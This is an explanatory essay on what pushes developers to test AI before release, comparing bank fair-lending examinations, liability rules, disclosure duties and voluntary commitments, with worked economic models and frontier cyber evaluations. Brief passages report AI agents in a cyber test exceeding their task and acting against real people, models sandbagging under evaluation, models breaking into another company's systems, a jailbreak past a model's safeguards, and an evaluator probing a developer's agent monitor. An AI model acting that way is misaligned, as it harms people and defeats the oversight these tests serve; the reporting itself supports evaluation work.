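# What makes AI developers test before release: inspection, lawsuits and voluntary commitments compared

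## What is pre-deployment testing, and what can make a developer do it?

Pre-deployment testing is any structured check of an AI system for faults, bias or dangerous abilities before the system is put into use or released to the public. It includes a bank testing the statistical model that decides who gets a loan, and an AI company testing a general-purpose model that millions of people will use for purposes nobody has listed. For both developers, testing takes staff time and computing, delays deployment, and may reveal things they would rather not know. They may test anyway because officials routinely inspect their work, because a court could order them to pay damages, or because they have publicly promised to test.

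### Two examples: a credit model and a hacking test

US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders check their models against that rule. A firm usually begins by rating the model's risk, and a model that approves or prices loans gets the most thorough check. Reviewers search its inputs for anything that stands in for race. Some firms keep red, yellow and green lists to show which variables are permitted.

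Then they compare outcomes between groups. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a model approved 60 of every 100 white applicants and 45 of every 100 Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.75. Outside mortgages, lenders rarely know an applicant's race, so they estimate it from surname and address.

The law targets disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate business justification, so a gap between groups is not illegal by itself. A lender that finds a gap may therefore search for a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA), an alternative model that performs about as well with smaller gaps. Most of the firms that Black and colleagues heard about remove one input at a time and retrain the model. A few build thousands of candidates and choose the fairest of those that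 perform within one or two per cent of the best.

Testers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, often check what harm people could do with them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026, could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level, a level at which no model had completed a task before April 2025. The harder task simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged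 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system. The result also depended on how much computing the model was allowed, since its performance was still rising when it reached the limit. AISI later received a newer version of the same model. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), that version completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to solve. A lender can measure a gap in approvals directly, but a test for a dangerous ability covers only one version of a model at one level of effort, and a failure to find the ability may only mean that nobody tried hard enough.

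### From the test to the release decision

Testing protects people only if someone runs the test, the test reveals the fault, the developer fixes it, and the developer delays or stops the release if the fix is not good enough. Any of these steps can fail even when the others succeed.

The test may never take place. A lawyer at one lender told Black and colleagues that the firm saw little value in statistical tests of models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it was unsure what it would change afterwards. An outside tester may also lack access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test. Problems with the tester's own systems can also interrupt testing. During one of AISI's cyber tests, AI agents with internet access went well beyond their task and acted against real people.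 *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before it resumed most of its work.

Even when developers test a model, they can miss its faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in real use. Some benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, and models with similar scores can differ in how often they make mistakes with real users. In experiments, some models have also performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Testers take past conversations with identifying details removed,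 have the new model write the next reply, and check the replies for faults. They therefore don't have to imagine every failure in advance, although past conversations are a weaker guide to new uses.

Finding a fault does not ensure that it will be repaired well. Many lenders keep race data from the people who build their models, fearing that its use in development would itself count as discrimination. At some of these firms, the builders are told that a model has failed and must change it without seeing the analysis. Repairs can also have side effects. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting it past its safeguards to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic added a small automated system, called a classifier, to screen requests. It told users that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding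 requests more often (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Developers can also make repairs before release, as some did after British and American government tests uncovered safety problems in their models (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*).

Whoever has authority over the release takes the last step and decides what to do about the test results. In the lending firms that Black and colleagues studied, the fair lending team advises and the business side decides. An executive may conclude that a fairer model is not worth its cost and accept the legal risk of the original. Anthropic, by contrast, gave only a small group of partners access to Mythos Preview, for defensive work, after its tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic's *System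 Card* (2026) states that the company's own safety policy did not require this restriction. The decision is good evidence that test results can change a release, but weaker evidence about what another company would do with the same results or what Anthropic would do next time.

Developers also have options between full release and no release. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

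### Who does the testing

The developer knows its system best and can examine every part of it, but it also wants to sell the system. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on AI companies' safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a model early to meet a launch date. They add that a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts.

Outside evaluators, whether hired or invited, bring a new perspective but usually depend on the developer for access and sometimes for money. For example, Anthropic reported tests of Claude Fable 5.1 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, alongside its own. Most outsiders work through an external interface and cannot see how the company uses or monitors the model internally. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that evaluators should be placed inside the company, with access much like an employee's.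 In a first trial in March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. This work is close to external auditing, in which an auditor checks a developer's tests or safety controls and need not run new tests on the model.

Government testers do not depend on developers' fees, and they can use classified knowledge of threats. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep pace with new models. Government testers can also make mistakes, even though they are independent of the developer. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary US scheme in which developers may be asked to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it first goes to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists'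 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch an error.

Who runs a test and why they run it are separate questions. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests new models under voluntary agreements, while a bank's own employees may run a test because they expect a government examiner to ask for it.

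### Inspection, liability and voluntary commitment

Inspection is oversight in which officials routinely check a firm's practices without first suspecting a breach. In bank examinations, for instance, officials review a lender's records, models and procedures. Black and colleagues contrast this with US employment law, where the responsible agency acts almost entirely on complaints from people who believe they have suffered discrimination. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* treats officials' information-gathering powers and wide discretion as central to such oversight. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), sanctions range from a letter to the loss of a banking licence, and supervisors use the milder ones constantly but hardly ever revoke a licence.

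Inspectors can act before anyone suffers harm, but they may not see every model before its release. An examiner on a regular cycle may first review a model months after a lender starts using it. In that case, the inspection can influence the release only because the lender expects it.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, and people enforce it through lawsuits. Because it acts after harm, it can affect testing before release only if a developer anticipates a lawsuit and prepares for it. Brundage and colleagues note that the standard of care, which determines what preparation is adequate, is unsettled for frontier AI, so a court may later find negligence in a decision that seemed defensible at the time. Test records can help a developer show that it took care, but they can also help the other side. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over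 relevant documents, a developer may have to produce results that it ignored.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep, and it takes effect whenever the company chooses. AI companies made such promises at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this arrangement is weak because companies write the commitments, define the risks, select the criteria and revise all of these on their own. But a promise can be made faster than a law can be passed, and it can cover dangers that legislators have not considered. *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, records OpenAI's view that voluntary commitments should suffice for pre-deployment testing. Outsiders' ability to hold a company to its word depends partly on whether they can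 read the terms. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had not published the voluntary testing framework it had finalised in August.

### A duty to test, an inspector and an approval gate

Debates about "mandatory testing" often conflate three arrangements that a legislature can adopt separately. A legal duty to test requires the developer to carry out the tests. Inspection means that someone checks whether the developer has done so. An approval gate prohibits release until an authority has cleared the product.

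If a law imposes a duty but provides no inspector, enforcement depends on someone discovering a breach later. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, companies design and disclose their own risk practices, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The law does not require a permit before release. In Illinois, private firms do part of the checking. Charnock and colleagues report that the state's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

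The United States began requiring medicines to be approved before sale after a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a similar system for AI, "release gate regulation", in which regulators would use independent tests to decide whether a company may deploy a potentially high-risk model. If the results did not satisfy them, they could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Unlike inspection, which leaves a product on the market unless officials act, a release gate keeps it off until they approve it.

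A government can stop a model after release without having had any duty or power to clear it beforehand. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* stated that no institution could force a frontier developer to withdraw a model. But in June the US government imposed export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to suspend both worldwide. Poireault reported that the government lifted the controls after 19 days and that CAISI's researchers tested the new safeguards.

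### Five questions for judging any mechanism

The same five questions apply to an inspection regime, a liability rule or a company's promise.

1. Does anyone run a test at all? A ban on discrimination or a pledge to act responsibly may leave a developer free to conclude that no test is necessary.

2. Does the test come before release? The answer depends on what counts as release. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. A model in internal use can already do damage: OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing.

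3. Does the tester look for faults or only for a defence? Black and colleagues describe "defensive documentation", in which a team gathers reasons that a regulator will accept for a model the firm already wants to use. The resulting file may look much like the record of an honest search.

4. Does the result change the release? Some lenders reject any fairer model that performs even slightly worse. Their search can be thorough and still have almost no chance of altering what they deploy.

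5. Does the testing continue when attention fades? Scandals pass, governments change and companies reorganise their safety teams. At the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a memo renouncing bias reviews based solely on statistical evidence essentially ended its checks for disparate impact, before the agency had changed the underlying regulation.

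## When does it pay a developer to test, and when does it pay not to know?

A developer deciding whether to test weighs the cost of looking for a fault against what it expects to lose by not looking. Economists have long studied similar choices in accident law. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, mostly assumes that people are risk-neutral, meaning that they weight a possible payment by its probability. They would treat a 10% chance of paying $100,000 the same as a certain bill for $10,000.

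In his first example, an accident would cause a loss of 100. Without precautions, the probability of an accident is 15%, so the expected loss is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the probability to 10%, for a total expected cost of 13. High care costs 6 and cuts it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is therefore best for society. Someone who must pay for all the harm chooses moderate care, but someone who never has to pay for accidents takes no care, because it would save them nothing.

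Testing is a peculiar kind of care, since it prevents harm only if a repair follows.

### The testing inequality

Suppose a product has a fault with probability *p*, and the fault does harm *H* if the product is released with it. The developer expects to bear a share *s* of this harm, for instance through damages or lost customers. A test costs *c*, including the cost of delay, and a repair costs *F*. Assume for now that the test always finds the fault and the repair always works.

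A developer that has found a fault will repair it if *F* is less than *sH*, the part of the harm that the developer would bear, because the repair saves it *sH* − *F*. Before the test, the developer knows only that a fault exists with probability *p*, so the test is worth *p*(*sH* − *F*) to it. If *sH* is less than *F*, the developer would not repair the fault, so the test is worth nothing to it.

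Outside pressure adds to the reasons for testing. If an authority catches a missed test with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *P*, skipping the test costs *qP* on average. If the developer has promised to test, outsiders may notice the broken promise with probability *r*, at a cost *R* to its reputation. Against this, a written test record may help people who later sue, which adds *D* to the developer's expected legal costs. The developer tests if

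*p*(*sH* − *F*) + *qP* + *rR* > *c* + *D*

where the first term is zero whenever *sH* is below *F*.

As an invented example, let *p* be 0.1 and, in millions of dollars, let *H* be 500, *F* 20 and *c* 5. Society gains 0.1 × (500 − 20) = 48 from a test that costs 5. Yet with no inspector, no promise and no legal risk from the record, the developer tests only if *s* is above 0.14. If the record adds 10 to its legal costs, *s* must be above 0.34, so a developer that expects to pay for a third of the harm would still not test.

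The threshold for repairing a fault is lower than the threshold for testing. Since 4% of 500 is 20, a developer repairs a fault it knows about whenever *s* is above 0.04. Between 0.04 and 0.14, it would repair a known fault but would not choose to search for one. In that range, a rule that only requires testing also leads the developer to repair the faults it finds. Below 0.04, the developer would test under the same rule but leave any faults it found unrepaired.

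The table gives the penalty for a missed test that would just make testing worthwhile, for a developer that has made no promises.

| Share of harm borne (*s*) | Legal cost of the record (*D*) | Penalty needed with routine checks (*q* = 0.9) | Penalty needed with rare checks (*q* = 0.05) | Fate of a fault once found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 5.6 | 100 | Released unrepaired |
| 0.10 | 0 | 2.2 | 40 | Repaired |
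| 0.03 | 10 | 16.7 | 300 | Released unrepaired |
| 0.10 | 10 | 13.3 | 240 | Repaired |

When *s* is 0.03 and the record carries no legal risk, *qP* + *rR* must exceed 5. An inspector who catches nine in ten missed tests needs a penalty only slightly larger than the cost of the test. An authority that catches one in twenty needs a penalty twenty times that cost. A court may hesitate to impose such a large penalty when nine in ten missed tests concealed no fault, and a small firm may be unable to pay it.

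Neither penalty gets the fault repaired. At *s* = 0.03 the developer would bear 15 of the harm and the repair costs 20, so it will repair a known fault only if it also expects a penalty of more than 5 for releasing it. That penalty makes repair worthwhile but testing less attractive. One time in ten, a developer that tests now has to spend 20 to avoid a loss of 15, which adds 0.5 to the average cost of testing. The expected penalty for not testing must therefore rise from 5 to 5.5. A penalty for releasing known faults gives a developer a reason not to test, unless there is also a penalty for not testing.

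Assuming a perfect test overstates the value of testing. If the test finds only half of the faults, its value to society falls from 48 to 24, still well above its cost, but the developer now needs an *s* above 0.24 to run it voluntarily. Developers also influence how good the test is. *Test Design*, a theoretical study of certification, concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate a market in which sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard. A rule that requires only that a test take place encourages developers to run the cheapest one that qualifies, and some lenders do test mainly to document that they have tested.

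### Liability and the value of ignorance

The share *s* depends partly on the law. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the law required. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compares how these rules affect people's willingness to learn how dangerous their activities are. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell's finding that strict liability leads people to acquire the socially best amount of information. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the details of the rule, in particular whether a court considers the decision to become informed or only the level of care.

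With the figures above, whether a developer gains by testing depends on what the court treats as negligence. If failure to test counts as negligence and the developer must pay for all the resulting harm, skipping the test costs 50 on average. Testing and repairing cost an average of 7 (5 for the test, plus a one-in-ten chance of a repair costing 20), so the developer tests. If the court asks only whether the developer repaired the faults it knew about, a developer that never tested pays nothing, while one that tests still spends 7 on average, so it saves money by not testing.

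Negligence can also make people spend too much on learning about risk, according to an argument by Kaplow and Shavell, also from 1992, that Bajtelsmit and Thistle report. Someone who meets the legal standard is not liable for the accidents that still happen, so knowing exactly where the standard lies can be worth more to them than to society. This reward for compliance is less certain for developers of frontier models because their standard of care is unsettled.

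These results assume that the people who may cause harm are risk-neutral and uninsured. Bajtelsmit and Thistle drop both assumptions and find that information can have negative value even when it is free. In their model, an activity is either safe or dangerous, and its owner can find out which before deciding how much care to take. Knowing leads to better precautions, but it also exposes the owner to the risk of learning that the activity is dangerous and facing higher costs. An owner who doesn't find out can insure against both an accident and the risk that the activity is dangerous, at an average premium. If this protection is worth more than the better precautions, the owner prefers not to know.

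Insurance can leave decision-makers with little to lose. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found outside directors of companies had to pay with their own money in only thirteen cases in 25 years. They add that insurers usually renew policies every year and can charge more after a bad record, so some of the incentive to take care remains.

Their model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes a competitive insurance market, insurers that can observe how much care a customer takes, and owners rich enough to pay for the worst accident. An insurer has no loss history for a newly trained AI model and would struggle to judge the developer's precautions, and a large enough disaster could cause more harm than any company could pay for. Where these assumptions fail, the developer may bear only a small share of the harm, whether or not it tested.

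### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

A developer may also be able to profit from publishing a clean result, which nine tests in ten produce in the example. If a clean result brought in an extra 5.6 million, a developer with *s* = 0.03 would test even without an inspector. It would then publish only the good results.

Requiring developers to disclose everything they find can reduce how much they test. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. In their model, testing is free. When disclosure is optional, buyers know that any seller could have tested, so they take silence to mean that the result was bad. Sellers with good results disclose them, then those with middling results do the same to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and so on until almost everyone has disclosed,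 a process economists call unraveling. When disclosure is mandatory, buyers can infer that a law-abiding seller who is silent has no result to report, so sellers can skip testing without buyers assuming the worst.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews evidence from markets such as healthcare, education and finance and reports that unraveling often does not occur in practice. One explanation is that testing costs money, so buyers cannot tell a seller who is hiding a bad result from one who never tested.

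*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) builds its model around that uncertainty. Each firm can learn how much harm its product does, at a price that varies between firms. In a simplified version, suppose buyers would pay 10 for a harmless product, and each product is equally likely to do its buyer harm worth 0 or 8. If disclosure is mandatory, buyers know that a silent firm has not tested, so they expect average harm of 4 and pay 6. A firm that tests sells at 10 or 2, which also averages 6, so it gains nothing by testing.

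Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary and half the firms test. The firms with good results announce them and sell at 10. Of the silent firms, two-thirds have not tested and one-third are hiding harm of 8. Buyers therefore expect average harm of about 5.3 from a silent firm and pay about 4.7. A firm that tests sells at 10 or 4.7, an average of 7.3, while one that does not test gets 4.7. Testing is now worth about 2.7, because a firm can hide a bad result and because buyers expect more harm from firms that announce nothing.

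In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, buyers differ in how much they want the product, and testing keeps some value under mandatory disclosure, though always less than under voluntary disclosure. Either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything that firms know, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to learn more but lets them hide the worst of what they find. The same trade-off exists under negligence, because firms in the model take the required care and so never pay damages. Strict liability removes the trade-off, because buyers expect full compensation and do not care about test results, while the firm wants to know the risk to set its price.

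More testing is not always better. In the simplified example everyone buys the product at some price, so the tests only change what each buyer pays. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes this kind of information from information that can raise the value of the thing sold. He concludes that voluntary disclosure encourages too much investigation and that sellers should have to disclose. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, however, mandatory disclosure gives the best outcome if buyer and seller start out equally informed, but not if the seller already knows more before investigating. AI developers usually know more than buyers before they test, because they watch their models throughout training.

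Tougher penalties for withholding information can also backfire. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) studied a seller who owes buyers damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages grow or the chance of being caught rises, plausibly because buyers who expect compensation are less wary of a seller who withholds information. A fine paid to the state would not reassure buyers in this way.

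Several assumptions behind these disclosure models fail for AI, most importantly the assumption that the harm falls on the buyer. A bank that buys a credit model does not suffer when the model wrongly rejects an applicant, and a company that subscribes to a frontier model is not usually the victim when someone else uses it for a cyberattack. Such customers have less reason to pay more for a clean test result or to distrust a developer that discloses none, so the market pressure that drives voluntary testing in Polinsky and Shavell's model is weaker. The disclosure rule would also still matter under strict liability, because outsiders and regulators could use the results to protect people.

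Polinsky and Shavell also assume that a firm can prove its result to buyers, for example by having a reputable outsider attest to it. It is hard to prove that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability, as AISI's tests of Mythos Preview illustrated. In their analysis, the firm also chooses its precautions before it learns the risk, so a test can guide purchases and prices but can't lead the firm to fix the product. AI developers can retrain a model or add safeguards after a test. When a disclosure duty discourages testing, society may therefore lose these fixes as well as information, which makes the problem more serious for AI than their analysis implies.

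Polinsky and Shavell argue that if the government could perfectly control how much firms learn, it should make them disclose all of it, because disclosure could no longer discourage testing. Real rules control testing only partly. US law requires bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not longer. Even so, the argument favours combining a duty to disclose with a duty to test. A law that forces developers to publish their results but leaves testing optional gives them a reason to stop testing, and a duty to run specified tests leaves them much less choice.

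### Racing against a rival

Competition raises *c* by making delay more costly. If testing would let a rival take 35 million in sales, *c* rises from 5 to 40, and the developer tests voluntarily only if *s* exceeds 0.84. Most of that extra cost is no loss to society, since the rival gains the sales. If both developers tested, neither would lose sales to the other, so an agreement between them could bring *c* back down, but each would gain by breaking it.

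*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this problem as a race between two developers. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, at a cost of 1, or skips them and moves faster. In the paper's main examples, a developer that skips precautions moves 1.5 times as fast, the race lasts about 100 rounds and the prize is 10,000. Skipping precautions also risks a disaster that destroys all the developer's gains.

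If the risk of disaster is 50%, each developer's average payoff per round is 51 when both take precautions and 38.5 when neither does. If only one takes precautions, it gets 0.6 and the other gets about 76. Each developer therefore earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 38.5 instead of 51.

At this speed advantage, the conflict arises when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers in the model learn to be careful without outside help. Below it, two careless developers do better than two careful ones, so Han and colleagues regard punishing all risk-taking as over-regulation. They also doubt that a regulator could measure the risk early enough to punish risk-taking only where the risk is too high.

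Their alternative lets developers commit to precautions before the race. The agreement takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs and then cheats loses speed as a penalty, but one that refuses to sign faces no penalty. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. In the lower part of the conflict range, the most successful strategy was to sign, take precautions if the other developer also signed, skip them if it refused, and punish cheating. Two developers using this strategy earn close to 51 each. If a developer refuses to sign, its rival skips precautions too, so the refuser can no longer exploit a careful rival and earns only 38.5. When the risk is low, developers that openly refuse to sign come to dominate, which is the better outcome in the model.

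Whether developers keep their promises depends on the penalty for breaking them. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed the agreement and then ignored it. Compliance was better when punishing slowed the punisher only a little. Penalties from an outside institution worked about as well as penalties from the rival, though halving them weakened the results in the conflict range.

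Han and colleagues' results are theoretical and use no data on real companies. Their model also leaves out harm to the public, since in a disaster the careless developer loses its own gains and nobody else is hurt. That is why a 30% risk of disaster can count as acceptable in the model, which would be hard to justify if outsiders bore most of the harm. The penalties also work only if someone can see that a developer has cheated. Skipped precautions are visible in the model, but a real AI company cannot easily tell how thoroughly a rival tested its latest system.

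A public pledge to test also lacks the condition that made signing pay in the model, because the company must test whether or not its rivals do. If the company bears little of the harm and no law requires the test, its only reason to keep the pledge is its reputation. If outsiders have a one-in-twenty chance of noticing a missed test, the damage to its reputation would have to cost the company more than 100 million to justify a test costing 5 million.

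## Do bank examinations make lenders test their models?

When a credit model wrongly rejects people, those people bear most of the loss, so the lender has little reason of its own to look for the fault. But US officials regularly visit lenders and ask what they have checked. Federal law has forbidden discrimination in lending for about 50 years, and lenders have used algorithms for most of that time. Black and colleagues think that lenders' programmes to comply with this law are probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness work in practice. Their study, published in June 2026, is the first in which researchers asked the people who do this work how they test models and why.

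### The interviews

The researchers contacted more than 100 people through their professional networks and referrals, and 35 took part. By main role, 11 were engineers, 7 were lawyers, 7 were regulators and 10 were outside vendors or other third parties. They came from dozens of organisations, and three had experience both as a regulator and as an engineer or vendor.

After six pilot interviews, the team wrote a separate set of questions for each role. It asked engineers about metrics and techniques, lawyers about how legal doctrine shaped their firms' tests, and regulators about what they had seen firms do. The interviews lasted up to an hour each and produced about 38 hours of audio. One researcher labelled the passages in each transcript, a second checked the labels, and the team then grouped about 1,200 of them into themes.

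This method relies on the researchers' interpretation. They did not measure how often two of them would independently label a passage the same way, and they usually report that "many" or "some" participants said something. The study is therefore good evidence of what some lenders do and how they explain it, but it cannot show how common each practice is.

### What the law forbids

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers every kind of credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages. Courts have applied both laws to disparate treatment and disparate impact.

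Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation shares with other banking regulators, gives an example. A lender finds a court judgment in a non-minority couple's credit report, discusses it with them, learns that it is an error and grants the loan. The lender then rejects a minority couple over a similar entry without discussing it with them.

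The manual's example of disparate impact is a lender that refuses all home loans below $60,000. The rule is the same for everyone, but it excludes more minority applicants because of their incomes or the price of houses where they live. The lender can defend the rule by showing a business need for it. Even then, the rule may break the law if another rule would meet the same need with less effect on the disadvantaged group.

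That last condition is especially important for models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers can almost always build several models that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Two models might each be right about 80% of applicants, while one approves far fewer women than the other. A lender that searches for a less discriminatory algorithm will therefore probably find one, although the improvement may be small. The law is unclear about who must search and how well the alternative must perform. Applicants would struggle to search because they don't have the lender's data or model.

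Neither law contains a general requirement to test a model before using it. The FDIC's *IV. Fair Lending* includes a checklist of measures against disparate treatment, but it tells examiners that no law or agency requires lenders to take them and that their absence is never a violation by itself. If lenders test routinely, the pressure to do so must come from something other than a written requirement.

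### How an examination runs

Several federal agencies examine lenders. Participants most often mentioned the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises large banks and many other consumer lenders.

Examiners decide which loans, period and groups of applicants to study, then ask the lender for records. An older appendix from the FFIEC, the council through which US banking regulators coordinate, lists what they may request from a lender that uses credit scores. The list includes recent monitoring reports, any disparate impact analyses, every cutoff score used during the period and the number of times staff overrode the model.

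Before or during the visit, the examiners complete a standard form using the lender's records, interviews and public information. The CFPB's *ECOA Baseline Review* (2019), which the bureau used until July 2026, requires examiners to note whether the lender tests its models for discrimination, how often, who runs the tests, what the latest test found and what the lender corrected. They ask similar questions about models the lender buys, whose sellers may not be subject to these laws. They also grade the lender's management, policies, training and monitoring on a five-step scale from "strong" to "critically deficient". The form doesn't require testing, but a lender that hasn't tested its models must tell the examiners so before they grade it.

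After the examination, the CFPB sends the lender a letter. In the template for this letter, *Supervisory Letter* (2023), examiners list "matters requiring attention", to which the lender must respond in writing. They can also state that enforcement staff will deal with a violation. According to the bureau's *Fair Lending Report* (2023), it must also refer a lender to the Justice Department when it has reason to believe that the lender has engaged in a pattern or practice of discrimination.

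Public enforcement actions are much rarer than examinations, so outsiders do not see most of the pressure on lenders. The CFPB began 31 fair lending examinations or targeted reviews in 2021, according to the trade publication Dodd Frank Update, and announced one fair lending enforcement action in 2022.

### From risk rating to justification memo

One participant explained that lenders start by giving a model a risk rating, which is higher the closer the model is to the consumer. Reviewers then ask whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and calculate how strongly it correlates with a protected characteristic. Inputs on a yellow list need further analysis before the model can use them.

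The fair lending team usually estimates applicants' race from their surnames and addresses, using a technique called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black rise from 40 to 60 to 160 to 60, which gives an estimated probability of 73%. The team can use these probabilities as weights when it calculates each group's approval rate.

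A 2014 CFPB paper showed lenders how to use this method, and many participants described it as the industry standard. One called it imperfect but said everyone could agree on it. But it has also given lenders a reason not to ask applicants about their race, especially since lenders that collect such data must by law test for discrimination, as Black and colleagues note. No comparable technique exists for most other characteristics, such as disability.

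Next, the team measures the gap and tests whether it is statistically significant. Suppose the adverse impact ratio is again 0.75, with approval rates of 45% and 60%. If each group has 1,000 applicants, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If each group has only 20, those rates mean 9 approvals against 12, a difference that could easily happen by chance. Another common measure, the standardised mean difference, divides the difference between the groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores. It can reveal a gap before the lender has chosen a cutoff for approval.

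One lawyer's firm uses a more lenient check. The firm compares each group's predicted default rate with its past rate, and considers the model low-risk if the predicted gap between groups is no wider than the past gap. A model with an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 could pass. The check may show that the model does not exaggerate past differences, but not whether an equally accurate model would reject fewer Black applicants.

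### Searching for a fairer model

Many lenders search for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) if the gap is too large by their own standards. Most participants reported relying on "drop-one" analysis, which removes one input at a time. For a model with 20 inputs, this produces only 20 alternatives, although there are more than a million possible combinations of inputs. It can also miss the source of a problem. If two inputs both reveal where an applicant lives, removing either one changes little because the other still reveals it. One engineer called drop-one an old method that no longer works.

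The few firms that train thousands of candidate models vary both the inputs and the settings of the learning algorithm, and accept a performance loss of up to 1 or 2%. Performance is often measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than one who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The hypothetical figures below show how much the choice of model depends on the loss a lender will accept.

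| Model | AUC | Loss compared with original | Adverse impact ratio | Lender chooses it if it accepts a loss of up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | None | 0.75 | 0% |
| A | 0.795 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 1% |
| B | 0.786 | 1.8% | 0.86 | 2% |
| C | 0.764 | 4.5% | 0.93 | 5% |

A lender that accepts no loss will keep its original model, even after an excellent search for a fairer one. When a search covers several thousand models, the one that looks fairest may do so partly by luck. Black and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend checking any improvement on data that the developers have not yet used.

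If the firm still wants to launch a model despite its disparate impact, staff often write a business justification memo for the regulator. One participant said the memo describes the model, lists its inputs and reports its performance and test results. It also states whether the team found any viable less discriminatory alternatives (LDAs) and, if so, why the firm did or did not adopt them.

### Why lenders say they test

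Every participant who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated unit that monitors compliance. Almost all believed regulators expected them to test. Earlier research found that companies outside these laws do not always have such units.

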